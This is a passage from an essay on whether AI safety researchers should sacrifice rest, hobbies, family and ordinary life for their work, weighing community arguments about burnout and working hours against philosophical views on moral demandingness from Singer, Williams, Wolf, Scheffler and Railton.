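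In 2022 Salamon put AI in the bottom right cell. She would not have been surprised if the danger peaked within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and she thought nobody had an accurate idea of how to make AI safe. Her conclusion depended more on the second belief.

### What hobbies are for

Salamon wanted the field to have people with deep scientific knowledge, good reasons to trust one another's word, and experience finishing projects of any kind, from films to buildings. In 2008 she had hoped that people worried about AI would do all sorts of science and engineering while watching for clues about the problem. By 2022 donors were offering about as much money as she had hoped for at her most optimistic, but she saw much less variety than she had wanted. Five people had told her, without being asked, that they had lost their serious hobbies or interests because of EA or AI safety,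 and she suspected the same of about 20 others. Many people told her they still set aside days to sit on a beach with friends but could no longer enjoy it.

These were people she happened to know. One commenter wondered whether they would have neglected themselves in any job, since the field attracts people prone to depression. Another commenter asked how an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more for AI safety than an hour spent thinking about AI.

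Salamon has since given something like an answer in *More details on CFAR's new workshops*, which suggests that a lack of psychological energy limits useful work more often than a lack of time or money, and that friendships and hobbies help supply that energy. CFAR's instructors now work there only a few hours a week. Salamon says this is enough to keep the workshops in their shower thoughts, and that the rest of their lives seems to give them useful ideas. But the workshops are about how people think and live, so an instructor's ordinary life is also research material. Someone who studies the insides of neural networks probably learns less about them from a weekend hobby, though they may still gain energy from it.

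Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, objected that much of daily life, such as watching videos, texting friends and trying to impress them, builds no abilities. If only one free hour in three builds any, the average free hour in the model is worth 0.1 units with three years left, so a project with more than a 10% chance of helping is a better use of the time. This calculation leaves out rest, which people need even when it builds no abilities.

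### Sixty-hour weeks

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought a lot of burnout might be acceptable, though he said he was very unsure. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying the 60-hour week, even if they burn out and leave alignment permanently. This is especially plausible if many more people will join the field later, because that would make work done now worth more than work done in five years.

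The munitions figures give Shlegeris some support, since they show 60 hours producing 59% more output than 35. And if the only alternative is that nobody hires this person, one good year followed by a collapse is better than nothing.

Salamon replied that the alternative is rarely nothing. Someone who just clears the bar adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, and they can still be useful elsewhere if they don't take the job. If the next candidate would have done the job 90% as well, an obsessive recruit who burns out after a year adds a tenth of a researcher's output for that year. Someone who stays healthy and adds a twentieth each year elsewhere overtakes them in the third year.

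She also doubted that early work is worth so much more than later work. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then so many others would have joined that her own effort would be negligible. Thirteen years later she still thought her effort counted. She expected most newcomers to become more useful as they learned, which would roughly offset the growth of the field.

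Her last point was that alignment needs people who notice when a project has stopped making sense and are willing to lose face by saying so. She expected more of this from people averaging 35 hours a week than from people averaging 60. Another commenter agreed that hours have little to do with insight and mentioned the mathematician June Huh, who is known for working only a few hours a day. Huh's example proves very little, since other mathematicians work all day, but nobody has better data on alignment researchers.

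Salamon said she would agree with Shlegeris if a single engineering project were the only way to make AI safe and a person's work on it would matter for only a year or two. She thought obsessive 60-hour weeks would probably produce more in that case. She also thought people might even feel saner working that way for as long as five years, if they kept holidays or a day of rest, because they could see why the work mattered.

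### Giving up what a person wants most

Salamon was also unhappy to see people set aside love or children because of AI. She suspects that giving up their deepest personal goals damages people's capacity to care about anything, including AI safety. She said this was probably her hardest opinion to justify.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked Salamon's post but objected to treating AI and daily life as separate. He argued that a parent who wants her children to go to college should both save for the fees and look for ways to stop AI from killing them before they get there. He thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite of Salamon's advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking down.

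Salamon agreed that there is only one world and that many people underestimate themselves, though she thought these were often the same people who burn out. Another commenter replied to Bensinger that four years at a top American college cost about $200,000 more than at a state college and might improve a child's education by 10%, but hardly anyone could reduce the risk from AI by 10% for that money. The same is true of time, since a career that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million makes the researcher's own daughter only that much safer. Nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, so a parent who cared only about her daughter would do more for her by driving carefully.

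Salamon then explained where her worry came from. Around 2016 she badly wanted a child but decided to wait until after superintelligence arrived, because she thought AI was coming soon and that she could help. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew and asked people around her whether the decision was harming her. They mostly thought she was fine, then and a few years later. But she gradually sank into what she called "a sort of bleached out depression", finding it hard to care about anything and easy to look as if she was trying. She thinks some part of her had never believed in the plan and had taken it to mean she was giving up.

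This is one person's story, and the depression may have had other causes. She says she was scared of AI all the time in those years while also running a demanding organisation. People who gave up on having children and felt fine have less reason to write about it. The story moved Bensinger towards her view, although he doesn't feel he is losing anything by not having children himself. If she is right, the danger is to people who give up something they want badly, and their saying they have made peace with the decision is only weak evidence that they have, which also makes her claim very hard to disprove.

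### Whether effort spoils judgement

In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone will burn out. He points out that people in AI safety can't be sure their work does more good than harm, so they need good judgement about it. Trying very hard makes people look for reasons to believe in their project and leaves them little time to question it. Other things being equal, they should therefore try less hard.

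Schmied lists many ways safety work could do harm. A badly designed law could concentrate power or increase the risk of war, campaigners could turn a political party against the cause, and a weak safety test could reassure people who ought to be worried. Safety research can also speed up AI, and the safety movement helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied is sceptical of some of these worries, but he quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works on AI safety, as putting the odds of his actions doing good at worse than 51 to 49.

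If the odds are that close, better judgement is worth far more than longer hours. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. An hour spent on it is worth 0.02 (0.51 − 0.49) of an hour that is certain to help. If better judgement in choosing projects raised the chance of helping to 55%, the value would rise fivefold, to 0.10. Going from 40 to 60 hours a week multiplies output by about 1.4 on the munitions figures. For a project that starts with a 60% chance of helping, the same four extra points also multiply its value by 1.4, as much as the longer hours do. At 80%, the four points add only 13%, compared with about 40% from longer hours.

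The argument is therefore strongest for someone drafting AI laws and much weaker for someone doing work that is very likely to help. It also assumes that working less would improve a person's judgement by a few points. Schmied says psychologists know that effort biases how people read evidence, but he cites no study. He also claims, more speculatively, that wanting something and expecting it are hard to separate in the brain, so trying to be objective can't fully correct the bias.

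Salamon's account of the old CFAR is the best illustration of his point. She judged workshop guests largely by whether they might work on AI safety, donate or spread the group's ideas, and was too tired to take an interest in people with unfamiliar skills. She panicked when anyone criticised CFAR in public, because she needed the staff to keep believing in it. Now that the instructors work part-time and have other sources of income and meaning, she thinks they can ask more calmly whether CFAR should change or close. But this change suggests that much of the distortion came from depending on CFAR. A part-time instructor with no other income might be just as afraid of the question. Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, doubts that CFAR has solved its old problems, and in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* he advised people not to attend the workshops.

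People can also punish one another for changing their minds. In *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, an AI safety researcher is fairly sure that alignment will be easy. Whenever he says so, people tell him that he can't be more than 99% sure and should keep working because of the remaining 1%. If his estimate of the danger really has fallen a hundredfold, he should at least compare AI safety with other problems again, even though 1% of an enormous stake is still large. That comparison is harder to make among people who have given up their weekends for AI safety.

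Schmied's readers found several weaknesses in his argument. One thought the field's collective judgement might matter more than any individual's, just as two biased lawyers arguing opposite cases can help a jury reach the truth. Schmied answered that nobody gets clear feedback about the far future, and that the most influential people in a field are often those who work hardest, so their biases spread. The same reader pointed out that doing less isn't neutral, since it leaves the future to everyone else. Another said that thinking carefully about one's plans is also a way of trying hard, so the real problem is rushing in a direction chosen in advance. Schmied admitted he was unhappy with how he had framed the argument.

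Idleness can distort judgement too. Someone who wants to go home at four has a motive to believe that extra work would be useless, that AGI is a long way off, or that an essay has justified trying less hard. Someone who rarely runs experiments also has fewer chances to discover they are wrong. Schmied admits that he would not be an extremely hard worker even without his argument. A researcher could test for both biases by writing down, before a break, what would persuade them to drop their project and what would persuade them to work harder on it.

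### What has changed since 2022

When Salamon replied to Shlegeris in July 2022, she thought transformative AI was probably more than five years away. Those five years end in the summer of 2027, and some well-informed people now expect AGI within two or three years. In The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Ajeya Cotra describes the next few years as a potentially short window in which AI passes critical thresholds. For anyone who accepts such a forecast, AI is now closer to the top row of the table.

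Short AI timelines weaken the case for some parts of ordinary life more than others, because some take longer to help. A night's sleep helps the next day and exercise helps within weeks or months, so both are worth keeping even if only a year remains. A friend who tells a researcher that her project has gone wrong can be useful within months. Taking up a second science in the hope that it will suggest a new approach to alignment may take a decade to help. That makes it much harder to defend as a contribution to AI safety than it was in 2022, though people can still do it because they enjoy it.

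More safety work also consists of well-defined tasks, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before its release. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans based on ready-to-use techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon, while building up AI safety research in China or backing politicians in junior offices is worth more if it comes later. A tester with three weeks before a release is in a situation similar to the one in which Salamon would accept 60-hour weeks.

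People can know exactly how to do a task without knowing whether it will make AI safe. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes how AI companies adopted safety policies that many people in the field had placed their hopes in. Several of those policies don't mention withdrawing a dangerous model, and Anthropic has since made its own much less strict. Someone who gave up their evenings to draft such a policy had a clear task and a deadline, but may have achieved little.

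So AI safety as a whole no longer fits in one cell of the table. A person can move between cells within a month, for example by spending three weeks in the top left and returning to the bottom right as soon as the model is released.

### Sprints, rest days and hobbies

Salamon doesn't object to short sprints, or to trying a 60-hour week to see how it feels. But sprints tend to run longer than intended. After reading her post, Pace noticed that he liked emergencies because they spared him from choosing what to do. A person who finds that a relief has a reason to keep working as if there were an emergency after it is over, so they should set an end date before they start a sprint. They could also choose a sign that they should stop sooner, such as a week of bad sleep, and tell someone who will hold them to it.

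In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Michael "Valentine" Smith, a co-founder of CFAR, suggested that if things still felt much the same in January 2028, the whole community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. He called this a stop-loss order, after the instruction investors give to sell a share if it falls to a set price. He compared AI safety to a house sinking slowly into quicksand. Frightening everyone inside makes sense if the house is on fire, he argued, but people can't stay alarmed for decades, and they end up exhausted as well as trapped.

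Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knows with fairly short timelines think 2032 to 2037 is the most likely period, so they would learn little from a quiet 2028 and could even become more worried about the years ahead. Someone who gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives before 2028 and a 50% chance that it arrives in the ten years after that would raise the second figure to 62.5% if it hasn't arrived by 2028. Habryka also expects the pressure to build steadily, with no single moment when the crunch begins. This is a good objection to using 2028 to judge how dangerous AI is, but a weaker one to using it as a time to ask whether people are sleeping, still seeing their friends and able to go on like this until 2037.

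A weekly day of rest provides the same check more often. One commenter on Salamon's post quoted Ben Hoffman's essay *Sabbath Hard and Go Home*. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life, and Hoffman argues that anyone who breaks it every week should conclude that they are living in a permanent emergency and that something is wrong. A researcher who works on one rest day in ten because a model is about to come out is using the exception as intended, but one who works on nine in ten can see from the pattern that something is wrong with their job.

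A day of rest may also be productive. A commenter who keeps the Orthodox Sabbath, and so can't go online or write anything down, often finds it the most productive day of the week. One Saturday, while reading a paperback picked up at random, the commenter thought of a possibly important problem that few people work on. The munitions workers and the consultants with a compulsory night off also give some reason to think that a fixed break reduces output less than people fear. Parents of small children may have to take turns resting, since looking after a toddler all day is not restful.

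Hobbies are harder to protect, because scheduling them won't help someone who has lost the ability to enjoy them. Salamon thinks people lose this ability by tying everything they do to one story about how they are helping the world, and she admits that the usual remedy is self-defeating. Someone who takes up pottery to become a better alignment researcher will soon be judging it by whether it helps their research. It may help to choose a hobby that makes its own demands, such as playing in a band with regular rehearsals or fixing a bicycle until it runs. Another commenter, James Lucassen, used to feel virtuous for staying late, even though he got less done the next day. He now considers it a failure of self-control, like eating the marshmallow in the famous experiment on children's willpower.

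Salamon has turned the argument into a rule for CFAR. Its staff can try things that turn out to hurt, but the organisation must not come to depend on people making their lives worse for a distant benefit to the world. She doesn't know whether CFAR can cover its costs under this rule, and says she will close it if it can't, rather than return to its old way of working.

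## Whether anyone is obliged to give up an ordinary life

Salamon defends ordinary life mostly on the ground that it helps people do good work, which may not be true for some people. A researcher might do slightly more for alignment if she gave up her choir, her weekly dinner with her brother's family and three weeks in Portugal every summer. Better data on productivity could help show whether she would, but it can't settle the moral question of whether she may keep them even if her work suffers.

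Philosophers call this subject demandingness, meaning how much sacrifice a moral view requires of a person. Most of the arguments effective altruists use about it date from the 1970s and 1980s and are about famine and money.

### From a pond to a career

By November 1971, war, a cyclone and poverty had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but the whole world had given about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give far more.

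Singer assumes that it is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medicine. His principle is that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter much less than the child's life. Singer thinks it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards away or in Bengal, or whether other people could help too. He also offers a weaker principle, which lets people refuse if they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. He thinks following even this principle would transform how people in rich countries live.

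Singer applied this to time as well as money. He accepted that, as the world is, people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", with some allowance for the fact that exhausted people get less done. This obligation becomes much more demanding when the stakes are large. A 40-year career that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 people in expectation, or one for every ten hours of work. Spending three of those hours at choir practice would then mean saving 0.3 fewer lives in expectation. At GiveWell's figure of about $3,000 to save a child, that is like withholding $900 from a charity.

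Singer thought that how much a person should give depends partly on what others actually give. He considered the objection that he need not give more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He answered that not everyone was giving £5. The same answer applies to a researcher who considers a 40-hour week a fair share because the problem would get enough attention if everyone able to work on it did as much. The researcher's obligation would shrink if enough capable people did join the field.

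A better objection is that the person at the pond knows that wading in will save the child. Singer wrote about harms that people have the power to prevent, and an alignment researcher has at most a tiny chance of preventing one. To conclude from the pond case that someone should give up the choir, we have to assume that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people counts as much as saving 8,000 for certain. Many people who would ruin a suit for the child would reject that premise, especially when nobody can check the estimate. But they can't dismiss small chances altogether, because a factory owner who exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death should expect to kill ten of them.

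### What a life is built around

Bernard Williams criticized utilitarianism, the moral theory behind such calculations, in *Utilitarianism* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, who defended the theory. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Williams pointed out that people can only be happy if they care about something other than happiness, such as a person, a cause or a career. He called the deepest of these attachments commitments. A utilitarian has to weigh her own commitments as just one source of satisfaction among everyone's, and drop them whenever doing so would produce more happiness overall. Williams thought this was absurd and called it an attack on her integrity, because a person's actions are supposed to come from what she takes seriously.

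In the passage reprinted as *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams tests the idea with two examples. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, could get a job researching chemical weapons. Somebody else will do the research if he refuses. Jim, a traveller in South America, learns that a soldier will shoot twenty captives unless Jim kills one of them himself. Williams thought that George should refuse the job, but that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should kill the one captive.

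Williams explains well why asking a researcher to abandon her daughter is different from asking her to give up a brand of coffee. He was especially troubled by cases where other people's projects create the need for sacrifice, as they do in AI. The researcher did not start the race to build dangerous systems, and it seems odd that companies should be able to cancel her plans for the next three years by speeding up.

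But people can also be committed to a cause. If a researcher has built his life around alignment, Williams's argument gives him just as good a reason to refuse when his friends tell him to go home. The case of Jim also shows that commitments give way at some point. Williams said that people need to know how far their duty to improve the world extends, but he did not provide an answer.

Williams may not have meant to protect every personal attachment. Marshall (2025), in a master's thesis, argues that he was defending only motives tied to a person's own ethical judgements, not private desires in general. On that reading, Williams's argument strongly supports a man who believes he owes his children his evenings, but not one who just likes watching football.

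### Why nobody has to want to be a saint

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. She is glad that neither she nor anyone she cares about most is a moral saint. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. No one needs any particular one of these pursuits, but Wolf thinks a life without anything like them is strangely barren.

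She claims that being as moral as possible is only one way of being a good person to be, and that people can have good reasons for what they do which are neither moral nor selfish, so a woman who spends ten years learning the cello doesn't need a moral justification for it. She does not think her argument proves that morality requires too little or too much.

In *Saints*, Robert Adams (1984) replied that real saints are nothing like Wolf's. They are often eccentric, many have offended people by being very truthful, and they tend to have an unusual capacity for joy. This is a fair objection to Wolf's portrait, but it weakens her main point less, since even a joyful saint isn't spending time on pursuits like playing the cello.

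Wolf gives people reason not to see every hobby as a small moral failure. But she is writing about what sort of person it would be good to be, while Singer's pond example is about what someone should do in a particular situation. Nobody thinks a cello lesson justifies walking past the drowning child. Wolf concedes that the extra happiness from a well-rounded life is "pathetically small" next to what the same person could do for the sick and starving. She says only that people should not be as moral "as much as possible", and she doubts that any theory could say more about how moral they should be.

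### Giving one's own life extra weight

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (first published in 1982), Samuel Scheffler (1994) proposes that morality itself limits what people must give up. Consequentialists say that people must always bring about the best outcome available, whether or not they measure it by happiness. Scheffler would always allow people to bring about the best outcome but not always require it. People would have what he calls an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give their own projects more weight than those projects would have from a neutral point of view.

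Scheffler rejects the idea that permission to live an ordinary life could be a quota, with people doing the most good they can half the time and whatever they like the other half. This rule would split each person into a perfect altruist and a perfect egoist, and it would allow a sadist to spend the free half torturing people.

The simplest version of the prerogative is a multiplier. Let *C* be what a person would lose by doing the best thing for the world, *L* what everyone else would lose if she didn't, and *M* the extra weight she may give to her own loss. She may go her own way if

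*L* ≤ *M* × *C*.

Scheffler does not give a value for *M*, and it is hard to find one that works when the stakes are as large as those in AI. Suppose a woman would rather be a musician than an alignment researcher, and that by giving up music she would lose a tenth of the value of a life. Her research would save 8,000 people in expectation. She may choose music only if *M* is at least 80,000. But a multiplier that large would also permit her to let the child in the pond drown to avoid losing 1/80,000 of the value of her own life, or about nine hours of a life of 30,000 days. Any multiplier small enough to require her to save the child at that loss would also require her to do the research.

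One way to resist the obligation is to deny that it grows in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, objects to Scheffler's account and suggests a prerogative in which reasons do not rise in proportion to the values and costs involved. On such a view, 8,000 lives saved in expectation need not create a demand 8,000 times as strong as one child does. Another way is to deny that the pond and the career are the same kind of choice, because the pond involves a particular child in front of a particular person and the career involves a forecast.

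Shelly Kagan (1982), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, says that almost everyone believes, uncritically, that morality leaves room for their own plans. He examines three attempts to justify this belief, including Scheffler's, and finds all of them inadequate. He may be right that nobody has a good proof. But people who feel sure that they are allowed to have a family despite the world's problems are probably surer of that than of any premise in the argument against it, though Singer would say the same was once true of people who saw nothing wrong in ignoring a famine.

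Scheffler also grants that, on virtually any moral view, a person's projects become dispensable if things get bad enough. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within three years could accept his prerogative and still conclude that it doesn't cover this case.

### Love that would stop if it did no good

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) keeps the rule that people should do the most good but argues that it leaves more of ordinary life intact than its critics suppose. He compares two devoted husbands. John says he looks after his wife because he knows her needs best and so is well placed to help. Juan says he loves his wife and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When a friend asks about all the needier people in the world, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people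 who try to save the world alone burn out or lose touch.

Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He wants to lead the life that does the most good, and knows that he won't manage it by calculating all day. He acts directly out of love, but would try to live differently if he came to believe that his way of life was morally indefensible.

Railton accepts that love and the greater good sometimes conflict. Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip, although the fare could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan did the wrong thing. But if Juan were the kind of man who would stay home and donate the fare, he would be less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, so he might do less good over his life. Juan therefore has the best character available to him,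 even though it sometimes leads him to act wrongly.

This is the most useful reply for someone who agrees with Singer and still wants to be a decent husband, because it lets him stop checking whether his marriage does enough good. But it still counts the trip as wrong, and some people will find little comfort in hearing that it's the sort of wrong a good person does. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton misidentifies the problem. They find Juan's love suspect, however warm his motives, because he would leave if the relationship stopped serving the general good. *The Alienation Objection* describes another utilitarian answer, that caring about the general good can simply consist in caring about particular people, including Linda. That makes Juan's love no longer seem cold, but it doesn't settle whether he should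 put Linda or the village first.

Short timelines make Railton's argument harder to use. Juan's devotion sometimes leads him to do less good than he could, but over decades it makes up for this because he doesn't become bitter and so goes on doing good. If only three years matter, there is less time for that to happen. However, few people can change their characters within three years, so a researcher may have to do her best with the one she has.

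Railton adds that how much people are morally required to do depends on how bad the world is and on what others and their institutions are doing. If a country has a good disaster service, ordinary people can stay at home after an earthquake, and would probably get in the way if they tried to help. He concludes that people should often support better institutions instead of trying to rescue the world on their own. For AI, that might mean pushing for laws or properly staffed public testing, so that safety no longer depends on the personal sacrifices of a few hundred people.

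### If rest is allowed only because it helps

People in the AI safety field usually defend taking an evening off by saying that rested people do better work. This is uncontroversial, and both Singer and a manager who wants more papers can agree with it. Scheffler carefully distinguishes his prerogative from this kind of defence, which assumes that people must do whatever is best overall and only makes a claim about what is best.

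A researcher who slept six hours, never got tired and thought as clearly at night as in the morning would lose nothing by resting less. If output is the only thing that justifies rest, she has no right to her evenings, while a colleague who gets headaches may go home at six. She would also have a reason to be pleased if she started getting headaches, because they would entitle her to rest.

Most people are closer to her position than they might like. On the munitions figures, someone who works 40 hours a week instead of 63 gives up 16 hours' worth of output. Research output may well peak at fewer hours than shell-making did, but the defence still justifies only as much rest as maximises output. It can't justify taking an evening off just to enjoy it.

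Someone who justifies leisure by its usefulness has to keep checking that it is useful. Wolf noted that a utilitarian could allow himself limited, carefully monitored time for the oboe, provided he was always ready to stop when it no longer served the general interest. She thought this made for a weak and rather peculiar passion. Someone in AI safety who goes swimming to be sharper on Monday may spend the swim wondering whether it is working, which can spoil the break.

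The therapist Hannah Boettcher, whose clients are mostly people trying to do good through their work, struggles with this herself. In the interview *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (Rodriguez, Moore and Harris, 2023), she admits to wrestling with the belief that any "capacity left on the table" is a moral error, and calls it quite a defensible position. But she replies that people who spend every spare bit of energy on impact risk burning out because they are always nearly exhausted, and that treating each moment of ease as an error is a terrible way to live.

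Only the second reply helps a researcher who isn't going to burn out. It works if her own life matters for its own sake and she is allowed to give it more weight than a stranger would, which is roughly Scheffler's view. In a strictly neutral sum, her lost ease would count no more than anyone else's. So anyone who wants to defend an ordinary life for everybody, including people with enormous stamina, needs a moral argument, not just studies of sleep.

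### Limits, wants and other ends

Julia Wise first faced the question of limits with money, because she used to feel that every purchase took money from someone who needed it more. She and her husband then began deciding in advance how much to give and treated the rest as theirs to spend, so buying a treat no longer meant depriving anyone. In "You have more than one goal, and that's fine" (2019), she writes that cost-effectiveness is a good tool for the part of her life devoted to improving the world, but not for every part. If she gives to a friend's fundraiser, for example, she does it for the friendship.

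Her limit partly resembles the half-and-half rule that Scheffler rejected, but she doesn't treat the rest of her life as free of morality, so most of his objection doesn't apply. Her method doesn't settle how high the limit should be, since someone who gives 1% and feels at peace has followed it as faithfully as someone who gives 50%. Money is also easier to set aside than attention, because someone on a holiday they have budgeted for can still start thinking about work.

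In a series of essays called "Replacing Guilt", Nate Soares wants people to give up the feeling of obligation altogether. When they think they should do something, he suggests they compare what will happen if they do it and if they don't, then choose what they want, all things considered. He doesn't expect them to do less, because he thinks people who care about the world will work for it more steadily if they aren't forcing themselves. This is good advice for someone who already wants to help and is making herself ill with guilt. But it doesn't answer Singer's question of what people ought to do, because it gives no reason to help to someone who has considered both outcomes and would still rather go to the beach.

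Tyler Alterman, an early organiser in the movement, came to a similar view after letting effective altruism take over his life for years. In "Effective Altruism in the Garden of Ends" (2022), he describes realising that he had made this demand of himself, and that helping others was one of several things he wanted for their own sake, along with love and dancing. He compares these to eating, drinking and sleeping. It would be odd to stop drinking because one ranked food above water. The comparison works well for a whole life but can mislead over a few years, because people can put off dancing for that long but not drinking. Alterman has to show that they shouldn't put it off when the stakes are high.

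Other effective altruists distrust these arguments. One, whose wife reminds herself to "do the hard thing", finds it suspiciously convenient when clever people conclude that they can do the most good through interesting, powerful and well-paid work. It is reasonable to be equally suspicious of someone who reads four philosophers and concludes that she need not give up her holiday. But difficulty is also a poor guide, since many hard things are useless. The same writer complains that effective altruism has little to offer people who are too ill, poor or exhausted to do much good, and a movement that admired only sacrifice would offer them even less.

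A senior manager at an EA organisation, who became severely anxious and then depressed, counts a week as a success if he finishes what he had put at the top of his list. He reasons that the list of good things to do is endless, so doing ten of them instead of one leaves it as long as before. This is a sensible way to stop work at night, but it is incomplete as a moral argument, because the second item might have helped somebody, however long the rest of the list is.

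### A sick parent in the critical period

Suppose a researcher believes that the next three years will decide whether AI goes well. Her mother has about six months to live and asks her to come home. If she goes, she loses a sixth of the working time she thinks will count.

The table shows the loss from that under three guesses about how much her work over the three years reduces the chance of extinction. The third column assumes that a colleague takes over and does the work 90% as well. The last column assumes that the total benefit to her and her mother of her going home is a tenth of the value of a life, and shows how much extra weight Scheffler's multiplier would have to give that benefit for her to be permitted to go.

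| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives lost, nobody takes over | Expected lives lost, colleague takes over | Extra weight needed (nobody / colleague) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,333 | 133 | 13,333 / 1,333 |
| One in 100 million | 13 | 1.3 | 133 / 13 |
| One in 10 billion | 0.13 | 0.013 | 1.3 / 0.13 |

Under Singer's strong principle, she should stay at work and pay for a nurse in the top row's case, and probably in the middle row's. In the bottom row's case, if a colleague can take over, the weight falls below one, so even someone entirely impartial should tell her to go. The table also overstates the loss if worrying about the hospital would make her less productive at work. If she would work at half her usual efficiency, leaving for six months would lose only three months' worth of work, and every figure would halve.

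Singer's weaker principle lets the researcher go to her dying mother whatever the numbers are, since missing her mother's death is plainly a morally significant sacrifice. Williams would object to her using a table to decide at all. Wolf's argument hardly applies, because most people regard caring for a dying parent, unlike playing the oboe, as a duty, so the researcher isn't choosing between morality and her own pleasure. Railton might say that she, like Juan, does the wrong thing by going, but that someone who could easily refuse to go would be a worse person to have working on a problem that depends on trust.

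Effective altruists usually ask who else would do a job, and here that gives the researcher a reason to go home to her mother. A colleague may be able to run the experiments, but while a nurse can manage her mother's medicines, nobody else can be there as her daughter.

She may go, except in the most extreme version of the case. To oblige her to stay, someone would need good reason to believe the figures in the top row, and no one can currently show that for any individual researcher, whereas it is clear what she would give her mother. If she were the only person able to finish a test that would stop the release of a dangerous model next month, she would have to stay, and Scheffler could agree that her own plans had to wait. She could then ask her brother to go first, and follow him when the test was done.

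She should be as suspicious of her reasons for staying at work as of her reasons for leaving. Working late on something important can be much easier than sitting in a hospital, and a person who dreads the hospital will be tempted to call the work her duty. She may also have options between taking six months away and taking none, such as working mornings from her mother's house, or handing over the project properly and coming back to it for two days a week. Her mother might prefer that too, since some parents would hate to be the reason the work stopped, though others want their children beside them all day.
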